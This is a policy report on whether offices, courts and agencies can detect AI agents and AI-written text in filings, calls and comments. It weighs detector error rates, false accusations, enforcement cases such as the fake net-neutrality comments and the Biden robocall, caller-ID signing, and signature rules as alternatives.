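People have found AI easier to recognise in live speech than in written chat. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people talking to nine voice systems, mostly for 20 to 60 seconds, and mixed these recordings with conversations between people. Online volunteers made 2,968 judgements about whether the second speaker was human. They judged the AI systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, so none came close to passing as human. The systems made sense and remembered what the speaker had said, but their rhythm, stress and emotion sounded wrong.

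The volunteers also mistook human speakers for machines, in 13% of the English conversations with people and 30% of the Chinese ones. A clerk who made errors at the English rate would wrongly suspect about one human caller in eight.

AI voices are more likely to pass as human in studies that use recorded clips. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners correctly identified AI-generated voices only about 60% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 listeners heard 16 short scam calls and were right 37.5% of the time. Most listeners mistook five of the eight human recordings for AI. The sample is tiny, and the human recordings were made by two actors reading a script, who may have sounded less natural than people talking freely.

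The difference between these studies probably comes from the task. People listening to a clip can judge only whether the voice sounds real, while people in a conversation can also judge how the speaker reacts. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) reports that 80.5% of people who talked to AI agents by video said they realised within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI. However, unnatural movements and faces revealed many of the agents, and a clerk on the telephone can't see these signs. Li and colleagues collected their judgements by September 2025, and voice systems have had more than a year to improve since then.

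*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* cautions that experiments with unfamiliar voices may underestimate how well friends or partners would recognise a cloned voice. Tax clerks seldom know the resident's voice, so they would rarely have any such advantage.

Software could listen instead, but researchers have hardly tested it on calls that agents make to institutions. *FEND* (2026) describes a system that tries to work out whether a human or an AI has answered a call. It was tested on 67 calls answered by AIs and 62 answered by humans. When an AI call was compared with a human one, the system used the timing of speech to rate the AI call as more likely to be AI about 95% of the time. All the AIs were call screeners, which answer a phone for its owner and ask who is calling. The researchers had no recordings of a personal assistant or other third-party agent conducting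 a call, so the result is little evidence of how well the system would detect an agent that telephones a tax office.

### Software that looks for AI text

Text detectors give each passage a score and label it as AI if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more human text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages written before 2020 and on matching passages from four AI models.

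Of the texts in the study, the product reviews, at about 80 words each, are the most like a short comment from the public. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested newer versions of three of the detectors in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. Some of its AI passages came from a plain request, while others imitated a particular author's style.

| Detector | 80-word reviews: human text wrongly flagged | 80-word reviews: AI text missed | 500-word passages: human text wrongly flagged | 500-word passages: plain AI text missed | 500-word passages: imitative AI text missed |
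|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0–0.5% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 0.5–5% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 1.7% | 0–1.6% | 4% | Under 1% | 18% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 31% | 26–51% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The best commercial detectors are much more accurate than their reputation suggests. But Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold using the same texts they tested it on, which makes the results for short reviews look better than they should. Epoch AI used the default settings, but its human-written texts all came from well-known writers. Neither study used tax objections, benefit appeals or comments on proposed rules.

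Comments sent to public institutions can be very short. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined submissions about AI to US federal agencies and set aside those shorter than two pages. These included 2,024 form comments, half of which had 113 words or fewer. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that most AI detectors have a recommended minimum length, and that Turnitin, a company that sells a detector to schools and universities, suggests 300 words. An office that followed Turnitin's advice could not test most of those form comments.

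Detectors may also wrongly flag some groups of honest writers more often than others. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an early test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. According to *Style as a Confound* (2026), these writers tend to use a narrower vocabulary, simpler sentences and more repetition, which makes their writing resemble AI text.

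Detectors have improved since then, but the bias has not gone away. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2026 comparison of 16 systems in which essays by English learners were more often labelled as AI. Turnitin has reported that its detector shows a significant gap only on texts under 300 words. Even if that is right, the gap would still matter to public offices, where short texts are common. There are also anecdotal reports of people and detectors mistaking autistic people's writing for AI, but so far there is less research on how often this happens.

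### When most flags are false

Suppose an agency receives 20,000 comments and undeclared agents wrote 1,000 of them. A detector that catches 90% of the agents' comments and wrongly flags 5% of the other 19,000 would make 900 correct flags and 950 false ones. Just over half of its flags would be false because the other comments outnumber the agents' by 19 to 1.

The result depends heavily on how common agents are and how often the detector makes a false accusation.

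| Comments by undeclared agents | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false | Share that would be false if the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% instead of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 180 | 990 | 85% | 35% |
| 5% | 900 | 950 | 51% | 10% |
| 10% | 1,800 | 900 | 33% | 5% |
| 20% | 3,600 | 800 | 18% | 2% |

The number of false flags hardly changes from row to row, but when agents are rare, there are few correct flags to set against them. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* gives an example of a low share. The institute ran the detector Pangram on 144 comments in two Federal Communications Commission proceedings, mostly from companies and interest groups, and Pangram labelled two as fully AI-generated. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human text would have added about seven false flags.

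A much better detector helps a great deal, as the last column shows. But an agency does not know in advance which row applies to it, and a supplier's error rate may not hold for the agency's own commenters. False flags may also fall disproportionately on a minority. If a tenth of the 19,000 honest commenters wrote in a second language and the detector wrongly flagged a fifth of them, that group would account for 380 of the 950 false flags.

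A more basic problem is that a text detector looks for AI writing and cannot tell who sent it. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* estimated that, by August 2024, AI had written or substantially altered 17.7% of the text in complaints that consumers sent to a US financial regulator. The method's error was modest, since it attributed only 1.5% of the text to AI in complaints from before ChatGPT existed. Many of the people who used AI may have asked a chatbot for help and sent the result themselves.

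Suppose people used AI to write 18% of the 19,000 comments they sent. The detector would flag about 3,080 of these comments, along with about 780 that people wrote without AI. Only 900 of some 4,760 flags, or 19%, would be for comments sent by agents. Even a detector that recognised AI text perfectly would mostly flag people who had used chatbots.

Software that looks for similar comments can group identical letters from one campaign, but *DOCKET* (2026), a collection of comments on US federal rules for testing AI tools, describes reliably detecting AI-reworded versions as an open problem.

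Detectors are more useful for estimating how much AI text an agency receives. In the first example, the detector flags 9.25% of all comments. The agency can subtract the 5% false-flag rate and divide the result by 85% (the 90% detection rate minus the 5% false-flag rate), which gives the correct share of 5%. This estimate depends on accurate error rates. If the detector really flagged 3% of human comments, the same 9.25% would mean a share of about 7%.

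Pew Research Center likewise does not treat the verdict of Pangram, an AI-text detector, on any single web page as definitive, a view it reached after running two versions of the detector on a large collection of pages. The versions agreed on 96% of the pages and gave fairly similar overall totals. But when most of a collection is human-written, two detectors can agree on most pages simply by labeling them human. On a scale that corrects for such agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the two versions scored 0.61.

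### Puzzles and behaviour on websites

A website can also test its visitors with a puzzle, often called a CAPTCHA, that should be easy for people and hard for software, such as finding the traffic lights in a set of pictures. The difference in difficulty has shrunk as AI models have learned to interpret images. Like a login, a puzzle at the start of a visit does not show who completes the form afterwards.

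Survey researchers use attention checks, which are questions designed to catch careless or automated respondents. In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the political scientist Sean Westwood tested an AI agent that answered online surveys by itself. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. Westwood built the agent for the study, so the result shows what such software can do but not how many survey answers already come from it. A council that consults residents through an online questionnaire could not rely on attention checks to keep agents out.

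Other defences measure behaviour, such as how fast a visitor moves through a site or how many requests come from one address. They are best at finding a single program that makes thousands of requests, but an agent contesting one resident's tax bill makes only a few dozen a year, about as many as the resident would.

An agent in the resident's own browser is especially hard to recognise, even when nobody is trying to hide it. The institution cannot see who is at the keyboard, and Loosemore warns that the agent's requests can carry the same login, cookies and device signals as the resident's.

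The website then has little evidence beyond the contents of the form and the timing of clicks and typing. Ordinary users click and type in very different ways. A password manager fills in several boxes at once, and a blind resident with a screen reader may never move a mouse. A resident may also type half of a form and leave the agent to finish it. A strict behavioural test would therefore risk blocking not only agents but also disabled people, some of whom need the website most.

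### What a false accusation costs

The harm from wrongly flagging a person as an agent depends on what the office does next. If an agency gives less weight to one comment among 20,000, the commenter is treated unfairly, but the rule will probably come out the same. The harm can be greater for someone waiting for a benefit, a permit or a ruling on a tax bill, because the office owes that person a decision. A month's delay may mean unpaid rent, and a rejected objection may be impossible to refile after the deadline.

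The accusation is also hard to answer. A plagiarism checker can show the copied passage, but as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* points out, an AI detector returns only a verdict and a score. A resident who wrote every word has no obvious way to prove it. If the detector makes more mistakes about people who write in a second language, those most likely to be wrongly accused may also be the least able to argue back.

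Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide how many false accusations it can accept, then set the detector's threshold to stay within that limit. Pangram was the only detector that met their strictest limit, 0.5%, without missing much more AI text. In a benefits office that received 200,000 honest claims a year, that rate would put 1,000 people under suspicion. If each had to attend an interview, the office would also need staff to conduct them.

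A milder response does less harm. Under the Illinois records rule, a requester only has to provide a simple statement, but someone who is ill, away or unable to understand the letter could miss the 30-day deadline and lose the request because of a mistaken suspicion.

Even if a detector correctly flags an agent, that may not justify withholding a decision. Someone entitled to a benefit does not usually lose that entitlement because an agent filled in the form. The office still has to establish whether the claimant exists, agreed to the claim and meets the conditions, and a detector cannot be used to check any of these.

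## How easily do determined actors get around these rules?

Someone who wants to hide an AI agent can easily get around a disclosure duty by saying nothing. Getting past an agent credential or an identity check is harder and often takes an accomplice or another person's identity. But most people who send agents to a public office probably have no reason to hide them, so a rule that determined actors can evade may still change what everyone else does.

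A willing actor follows a rule after learning of it, as long as compliance is easy. A careless actor doesn't check the rules but isn't trying to deceive anyone, like a firm whose agent never identifies itself because nobody thought to set it up to do so. A determined actor intends to hide that an AI is acting, who runs it, or whom it acts for.

| Rule | Willing actor | Careless actor | Determined actor |
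|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose AI | Adds a label, or uses an agent that adds one | Complies if the provider builds the label in, or after a warning | Stays silent and risks a penalty only if someone finds out |
| Agent credential | Gets easier access and a record of what the principal allowed | Obtains one if access depends on it, but may guard it badly | Uses a route meant for people, or gets a credential under a false name |
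| Identity proofing | Proves their identity once, with some inconvenience | Has to pass the check, but may share the login afterwards | Has to borrow or steal an identity |

An evader can also have a person submit what the agent prepared. The office cannot tell whether that person reviewed it, and EU law does not require disclosure if they reviewed it properly. Evaders can also avoid the duties that the EU places on providers by using software that no provider controls.

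No public authority appears to have penalised anyone for using an undeclared AI agent to deal with a government office. Past enforcement cases involve people who used fake names, automated calls or simpler bots.

### What fake comments cost their suppliers

New York's attorney general settled with six companies that supplied fake comments to the net neutrality docket. The counts for the 2021 settlements come from Insurance Journal and the payments from Inside Towers' *NY AG Fines Companies That Spammed FCC With Fake Comments*. IT World Canada's *Three firms fined for fabricating comments on net neutrality* gives both figures for 2023.

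| Supplier | Fake comments | Payment | Payment per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent (2021) | About 4.8 million | $3.7 million | 77 cents |
| React2Media (2021) | About 329,000 | $550,000 | $1.67 |
| Opt-Intelligence (2021) | More than 250,000 | $150,000 | Under 60 cents |
| LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient (2023) | More than 2.4 million | $615,000 | Under 26 cents |
| All six | About 7.8 million | $5.0 million | About 64 cents |

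The true penalty for the net neutrality comments may be lower, because the settlements may also cover other work. The three companies that settled in 2021 had also worked on more than 100 other campaigns (Shepardson, 2021).

The campaign's sponsors had spent a little under 50 cents per comment or letter, so the suppliers together paid more in settlements than the campaign's whole budget. Penalties of that size would deter a company that expected to be caught, but if investigators caught one such campaign in ten, a supplier could expect to pay about 6 cents per fake comment. The settlements also came four and six years after the comments, long after the vote the comments were meant to influence. Fluent said its settlement would have "little impact" on how it served clients, since it had already made most of the required changes.

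The broadband companies that funded the campaign paid nothing to New York, for lack of evidence that they directly knew of the fraud. One supplier had copied people's details from a data breach, and the organisers had hidden the industry's involvement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). Sponsors have a reason not to ask where the names came from if their liability depends on what they knew.

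### The robocall that imitated President Biden

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in an AI-generated voice that sounded like President Biden's. Prosecutors said it suggested that people who voted in the primary could not vote in November. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the message, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

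The FCC had more success with civil penalties. It fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). A month earlier, Lingo Telecom, the phone company that transmitted the calls, had agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC first sought (WBUR, 2024).

The FCC counted 3,978 of these calls on Lingo's network, which puts Kramer's fine at about $1,500 per call, more than 2,000 times the average penalty for a fake comment. The acquittal also shows that admitting to using an AI imitation may not be enough for a conviction, because prosecutors still have to prove every element of a particular crime.

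### California's bot law

Nobody appears to have reported an enforcement case under California's bot law in the seven years since it took effect, though officials may have sent warnings or reached settlements without publicity.

Before the law took effect, Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) predicted that its intent requirement would make cases harder to prove. Prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair-competition law. The trade publication AdExchanger doubted that the attorney general would prioritize such cases, and noted that an automated account is hard to tell from an anonymous one.

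The law firm Cooley points out that the statute does not require every bot to identify itself, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of how many do.

### AI campaign videos

By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had counted 220 American campaign videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

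No federal rule requires a label when a political advertisement uses AI, and Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute many of the missing labels to a patchwork of state laws. The figure therefore does not mean that 70% of the videos broke the law. The published count does not separate videos that a state law covered from the rest, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate from it. Some videos used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake, while others made an opponent appear to say things they never said.

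The count is better evidence of how rarely campaigns disclose AI use when disclosure is often not required. The true share of unlabelled videos may be higher, because the researchers found some videos by searching for AI disclaimers. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) reported an earlier count of 164 advertisements, in which 69% had no disclaimer and these accounted for 78% of the spending. The average unlabelled advertisement therefore cost about 60% more than the average labelled one.

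Many of these sponsors were candidates or well-known political groups that were hardly trying to hide. They probably left off the label because they didn't care or feared it would put voters off, and a clear duty to include one could overcome either reason. Makers of AI agents have a similar record, judging by the 2025 survey of agents on the market.

### Caller ID signatures

American telephone companies have run the closest thing to a large trial of mandatory identification on an open network. Callers can spoof their numbers, making a false one appear on the recipient's screen. In 2019 Congress required phone companies to adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for signing caller ID, and they have been introducing it for about five years.

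The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a signed record, which contains the calling number, the company's name and a grade. The recipient's phone company uses a public key to check that the signature is genuine. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) sets out the grades:

- A means that the company knows its customer and has verified that the customer may use the number.
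- B means that it knows the customer but has not verified the number.
- C means that it can confirm neither, as with many calls from abroad.

A phone company needs a certificate to sign calls and must renew it periodically. Signed calls resemble signed web requests from agents, except that the phone company signs on its customer's behalf. Even a correct A grade has limits. The FCC (2025) acknowledged that authentication can show whether a number is fake but often does not tell people who is calling.

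About 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature in August 2026, the highest share so far (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026), up from 38.0% in September 2025 (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025*, 2025). TransNexus sells call-authentication software and draws its figures from hundreds of phone companies.

Much of the gap lies with smaller companies. The telecoms data company TNS (2026) reports that 85% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. The standards also work only on internet-based networks, so a legitimate call that travels over older equipment can arrive unsigned. The Independent reports that only 44% of phone companies had fully installed the required technology in 2025, down from 47% a year earlier.

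### Unwanted calls with valid signatures

Calls with lower grades are more likely to be robocalls. In August 2026, TransNexus identified 1.6% of A-grade calls as robocalls, compared with 3.8% of B-grade and 7.8% of C-grade calls. But a phone company that blocked all C-grade calls would mostly block calls that weren't robocalls.

The FCC cites an estimate from Numeracle, a caller-identity company, that 48% of illegal calls also get an A, the best grade. Some of those grades may be correct, because a swindler who rents a telephone number has the right to use it. Similarly, an operator with a valid key can send an agent to file a false claim.

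Other figures are better evidence that phone companies give grades they shouldn't. TNS told the FCC that in the first half of 2025, certain large carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers gave an A to 57%. Those grades were wrong because nobody can have a verified right to use an invalid number. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large companies and found that more than half had an A or a B. That result is harder to interpret because a carrier can give a B without verifying the caller's right to use the number.

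The phone company Lingo gave an A, the rating that vouches for a caller's right to use a number, to all 3,978 of the fake Biden calls that the FCC counted. It relied on its customer's assurance that the customer could use the numbers. Phone companies have a financial reason to be careless, because the callers they vouch for are their paying customers. An operator that vouches for its own AI agents would have the same conflict of interest.

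In an analysis that the FCC cites, 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls examined, although the FCC's robocall database lists nearly 11,000 providers. Regulators can therefore do a lot by removing a few companies. On 2 September 2026, the FCC (2026) barred 14 providers from American networks and gave the other providers two days to start blocking calls from those 14.

### Whether signatures reduced unwanted calls

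Total robocall volume changed little for years. The call-protection company YouMail counted about 50 billion to 55 billion robocalls in each of the past five years, including 52.5 billion in 2025, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. The total fell to 48.7 billion in the 12 months to July 2026, the lowest for any 12-month period since September 2022, although monthly volume had been rising since October 2025 (ConsumerAffairs, 2026).

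These totals include calls that people want. But scam and telemarketing robocalls alone rose from 2.14 billion a month in 2024 to 2.56 billion a month in 2025, according to the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. This 20% increase came four years after phone companies were required to start fighting such calls (Public Interest Network, 2025).

However, the FTC received about 48% fewer complaints about unwanted calls in the 2025 fiscal year than in 2021. Phone companies may be blocking or labelling more of the worst calls before anyone answers them, but people may also have stopped bothering to complain.

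Without a comparable country that lacked the rule, these figures cannot show how much signatures reduced unwanted calls. Calls might have increased much more without them. The system was also half-finished, so an evader could choose a company that signed carelessly or didn't sign at all. Still, a great many unwanted calls can remain after several years of mandatory identification, even on a network whose regulator can disconnect the companies that carry them. No regulator has a comparable list of AI agent operators to disconnect, since anyone with a suitable computer can run an agent.

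Stricter checks would put more of the burden on honest callers. In 2026 the FCC proposed rules on what phone companies must find out about their customers. Liu and Quintin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argue in *The FCC's Spam Call Proposal Is Just a Data Collection Scheme* that the rules would make companies collect personal information from everyone who wants a phone number without stopping unwanted calls. Their prediction of failure is untested, but their concern about scale is justified. The United States has about 471 million retail telephone connections, so checking fewer than 11,000 phone companies more closely is far less intrusive than checking every customer. For AI agents, this is a reason to check the operators that serve many people before asking more of each resident.

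### The case for rules that evaders ignore

A disclosure duty can make determined actors who ignore it liable when they are caught. Without the duty, the operator of an undeclared agent may have done nothing unlawful. The duty lets an authority act on the missing disclosure without also proving that the agent caused a loss. This works best against companies with customers, bank accounts and records, such as Lingo and Fluent, and would do little against an anonymous person abroad.

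Rules can also make evasion more expensive, which is an explicit aim of the FCC's proposals for phone companies. The effect depends on how much an evader stands to gain. Fake-student fraud in California yielded only about $9 per application, so a check that cost fraudsters $20 per attempt could make most of it unprofitable. The same check would do little to deter someone seeking thousands of dollars in unemployment benefits. A duty to disclose adds almost no cost, because an agent can file a thousand undeclared forms as cheaply as a thousand declared ones. Credentials and identity proofing can raise the cost if each credential or verified identity is hard to obtain and the office limits what its holder can do with it.

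The more ambitious argument is that once honest agents identify themselves, any agent that doesn't will look suspicious. Economists similarly argue that if sellers with good products can prove their quality cheaply, buyers will assume the worst about a seller who offers no proof.

### When silence tells an office something

Suppose a tax office receives 10,000 objections. People file 8,000 of them, honest agents file 1,900, and agents whose operators are hiding something file 100. The hidden agents never declare themselves. The table shows how much the office learns when a filer doesn't declare itself an agent, first on the office's ordinary website and then on a connection that only agents use.

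| Share of honest agents that declare | Undeclared filings if people and agents share a website | Share of these from hidden agents | Undeclared filings if only agents use the connection | Share of these from hidden agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1.0% | 2,000 | 5% |
| 50% | 9,050 | 1.1% | 1,050 | 10% |
| 95% | 8,195 | 1.2% | 195 | 51% |
| 99% | 8,119 | 1.2% | 119 | 84% |

On the shared website, a missing declaration is almost no evidence of evasion, even if 99% of honest agents declare, because people file most of the objections and have nothing to declare. It becomes useful evidence only if the office has another reason to believe that the sender is an agent. The office could reserve a connection for agents, but an evader could still use the ordinary website. Detection software might also help identify agents, but its mistakes would make the office's suspicions less reliable.

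Even on a connection that only agents use, silence suggests concealment only if nearly all honest agents declare themselves. If only half do, nine in ten silent agents are honest. Neither the agents on the market in 2025 nor the phone network, where about 45% of calls arrive unsigned, comes close to near-universal compliance.

Honest agents must also be able to identify themselves without being put at a disadvantage. If an office delays labelled objections or gives them less weight, residents will look for agents that leave the label off, and many undeclared agents will then be working for honest people. The declaration must also reach the office intact. If an online form had no place for one, every agent using it would look evasive, much as old telephone equipment can leave a legitimate call unsigned.

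The argument also fails if evaders can make the same declaration as everyone else. An impostor's agent could truthfully say that it is an AI and falsely say that it acts for a named resident. If silence began to attract attention, a careful impostor would make the declaration too. On the phone network, the ten providers with the highest proportion of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed in August 2026. To prevent this, the declaration has to include something that an impostor cannot easily obtain, such as a mandate signed by the real resident.

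These conditions are hard for a clerk to meet with only an objection to go on, but easier for investigators who already have the operator's records. If the records show that an agent filed the objection and that its operator had turned off a label the agent normally adds, the missing label is good evidence that the operator meant to hide the agent's involvement.

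## What can an institution do when it cannot tell?

An office that cannot tell whether an AI agent is acting can still protect itself with rules that treat every filer alike. It can make a named person answer for each filing, limit what a filing can do, ask a sample of the people named whether they agreed, or rely less on the number of submissions.

| Measure | Where it works best | Where it fails |
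|---|---|---|
| Personal signature | Court papers, patent filings, tax objections | Someone else used the name, or the signer has little to lose |
| Limits, confirmation, delay and undo | Payments, account changes, individual cases | The step cannot be reversed, or waiting does serious harm |
| Check on a sample | Mass comments, petitions | The people named cannot be reached or do not reply |
| Less reliance on volume | Proposed rules, local plans | The law counts names or gives each person a right to a decision |

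### A person who answers for the filing

The best-known rule of this kind is Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. According to Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, a lawyer must sign every pleading and motion, and people without a lawyer must sign their own. The signer must also give an address, an email address and a telephone number. By signing, they certify that they have made reasonable inquiries and believe the paper has a proper purpose, a basis in law and evidence for its facts. If it lacks any of these, the judge can sanction the signer without first determining whether a person, a chatbot or an agent wrote it.

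The US Patent and Trademark Office holds everyone who files with it, including inventors without a lawyer, to much the same standard. Its *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024) requires a natural person to enter their own signature. Neither a secretary nor an AI tool may type a lawyer's name, even on the lawyer's instructions. AI may draft papers, fill in forms and upload documents, but it cannot hold an account. A signer who trusts the tool without checking its work has not made a reasonable inquiry. Applicants have no general duty to disclose that they used AI, although the office can ask.

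A typed name looks the same whoever enters it, so the patent office probably could not detect an agent that signed for its principal. But the principal would still be responsible for what the agent filed. By contrast, an office cannot enforce a duty to disclose AI until it shows that AI was involved.

A signature doesn't help if someone used the name without permission, because the office will trace it to the victim. Signatures also work poorly for anonymous comments, since signers have to give a name.

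### Court orders on disclosing AI

In 2023, after two New York lawyers filed a brief with citations that a chatbot had invented, several American judges began requiring people to disclose their use of AI or certify that they had checked its output. Courts have since taken different approaches.

Some judges have kept orders that require certificates about AI use. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports that federal judges in western North Carolina told lawyers to certify with every brief that AI had not helped prepare it. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes an order by Judge Broderick that requires a certificate from parties who use generative AI for drafting, but not from those who use it only for research.

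Other courts and judges have decided they don't need a special rule. Law360 reports that Judge Fuentes withdrew an earlier order as unnecessary and slightly burdensome. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered and rejected a rule on AI in filings, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts reports that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, has no plans for AI orders either, though one of its judges warned in June 2026 that lawyers who cite non-existent cases should expect sanctions.

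Two large state court systems have chosen to rely on the filer's signature. The Florida Supreme Court's *In re* order of 28 May 2026 replaced local disclosure requirements with a single rule that all Florida courts must use. Anyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". If that is untrue, a judge can strike out the document, dismiss the case or order costs. The rule also covers people without lawyers, according to Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026).

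Since 1 June 2026, New York's court policy has been that lawyers and parties should not have to disclose AI use. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) justifies this on the ground that their duties are the same whether or not they used AI. It offers judges a model rule under which signing a court paper certifies that the signer has reviewed it and found nothing fabricated. Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026) reports that an advisory committee had recommended this approach over a ban or a disclosure requirement.

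This makes sense for court papers, because a judge mainly needs to know whether the cited cases exist. It would be less useful to an agency that wants to know whether 500 comments come from 500 people.

### The avatar in a New York appeal court

Courts have been stricter about who speaks at a hearing. On 26 March 2025, a New York appeal court was due to hear Jerome Dewald, who had no lawyer, in an employment dispute. The court had allowed him to play a recorded video. *A man who used an AI avatar in court* (Neumeister, 2025) reports that the video showed a smiling young man in a sweater who began to address the judges. Within seconds, Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels asked whether the man was counsel for the case.

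Dewald answered, "I generated that. That's not a real person." The judge had the video turned off, objected to being misled and let Dewald continue in person. Dewald later apologised and explained that he had meant the avatar to present the argument without his usual mumbling and stumbling.

The avatar was a recording, not an AI agent, and the court always knew whose case it was, so a signature would have changed nothing. The judge wanted to be told about the avatar beforehand, when Dewald asked to play a video. Daniel Shin, who researches court technology, told Neumeister that people without lawyers usually get no instructions about the risks of synthetic video. A question on the application form would have prevented the problem. Disclosure works well here because a hearing involves few people, and the judges can ask each of them directly and see who answers.

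### Whether signatures have kept out bad filings

Signature rules have not stopped people from citing cases that AI invented. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It held an estimated 712 decisions worldwide in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 American ones, according to the legal software company Vaquill.

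Even lawyers, who can lose their licences, keep making this mistake. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. One reason may be that signing has become routine. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, writes that lawyers often sign court documents without considering what signing means. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge recently found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over invented authorities, but did not fine the third, who had received the filing at the last minute.

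People without lawyers usually face milder consequences. Of the 50 most recent decisions in Charlotin's database at the end of May 2026, 30 involved people who represented themselves. Courts ordered only three of them to pay anything, at most $1,000. Most of the rest received a warning, an admonishment or no recorded sanction. This leniency is fair to people who did not know that a chatbot can invent a case, but the signature then puts little pressure on them. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* quotes a federal judge who concluded that lesser sanctions "have been insufficient to deter the conduct" and that penalties should rise.

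All these counts include only mistakes that a court noticed, so closer checking would raise them even if filings were getting better. They also leave out every lawyer who checked a citation because they had to sign. Bloomberg Law's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* notes that nobody collects central data on whether sanctions or disclosure orders deter anyone.

There is better evidence that signatures do not hold down the number of cases. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil filings. People without lawyers filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT's release and 6,423 afterwards, although Rule 11 required each of them to sign personally. Cases filed by lawyers fell slightly. AI may not be the only cause, but *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) found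 that self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more in ordinary cases than in petitions from the same districts by prisoners, who presumably had less access to AI.

Cohen-Sasson also looked for complaints whose style resembled AI writing. Among complaints that were not written on a standard court form and whose cases had finished, courts dismissed 61.1% of the AI-like ones and 53.6% of the others. The people who signed the AI-like complaints may well have believed their claims, and a signature is a better safeguard against carelessness and lies than against weak claims made in good faith.

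A signature works best when the office can easily check what the signer has vouched for. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs to test whether AI could verify citations. GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, caught every non-existent case and 97.1% of citations that paired one case's name with another's reference. It caught only 18.2% of wrong page references, largely because free databases often leave out the official page numbers.

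A tax office has an easier task, because it already holds records of addresses, floor areas and recent sales. It could compare each objection with those records and return any with obvious errors to the person who signed it. This would have caught the Dutch objection about the vanished mill, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### Limits on what a filing can do

Loosemore proposes controls that work even when software provides no evidence of who sent it: capping what can happen in one go, checking again with the person before anything unusual or irreversible, issuing a receipt, and providing a way to undo the result. A delay before irreversible steps would complement these controls, because a receipt is of little use if the money has gone by the time the resident reads it.

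For the property-tax case, the controls might look like this. The periods are illustrative.

| Step | Control | What it prevents | Cost to an honest resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| File an objection | One open objection per home, with a page limit | Repeated or enormous filings about one home | A complicated case needs permission for more pages |
| Confirm it | A message to contact details the office already holds | Objections the resident never approved | A few minutes, or several days by post |
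| Withdraw it | The withdrawal takes effect after seven days | Loss of the case through an agent's mistake | A settled case closes a week later |
| Change the bank account for refunds | A notice to the old contact details and a ten-day hold | Theft of the refund | The refund arrives ten days later |

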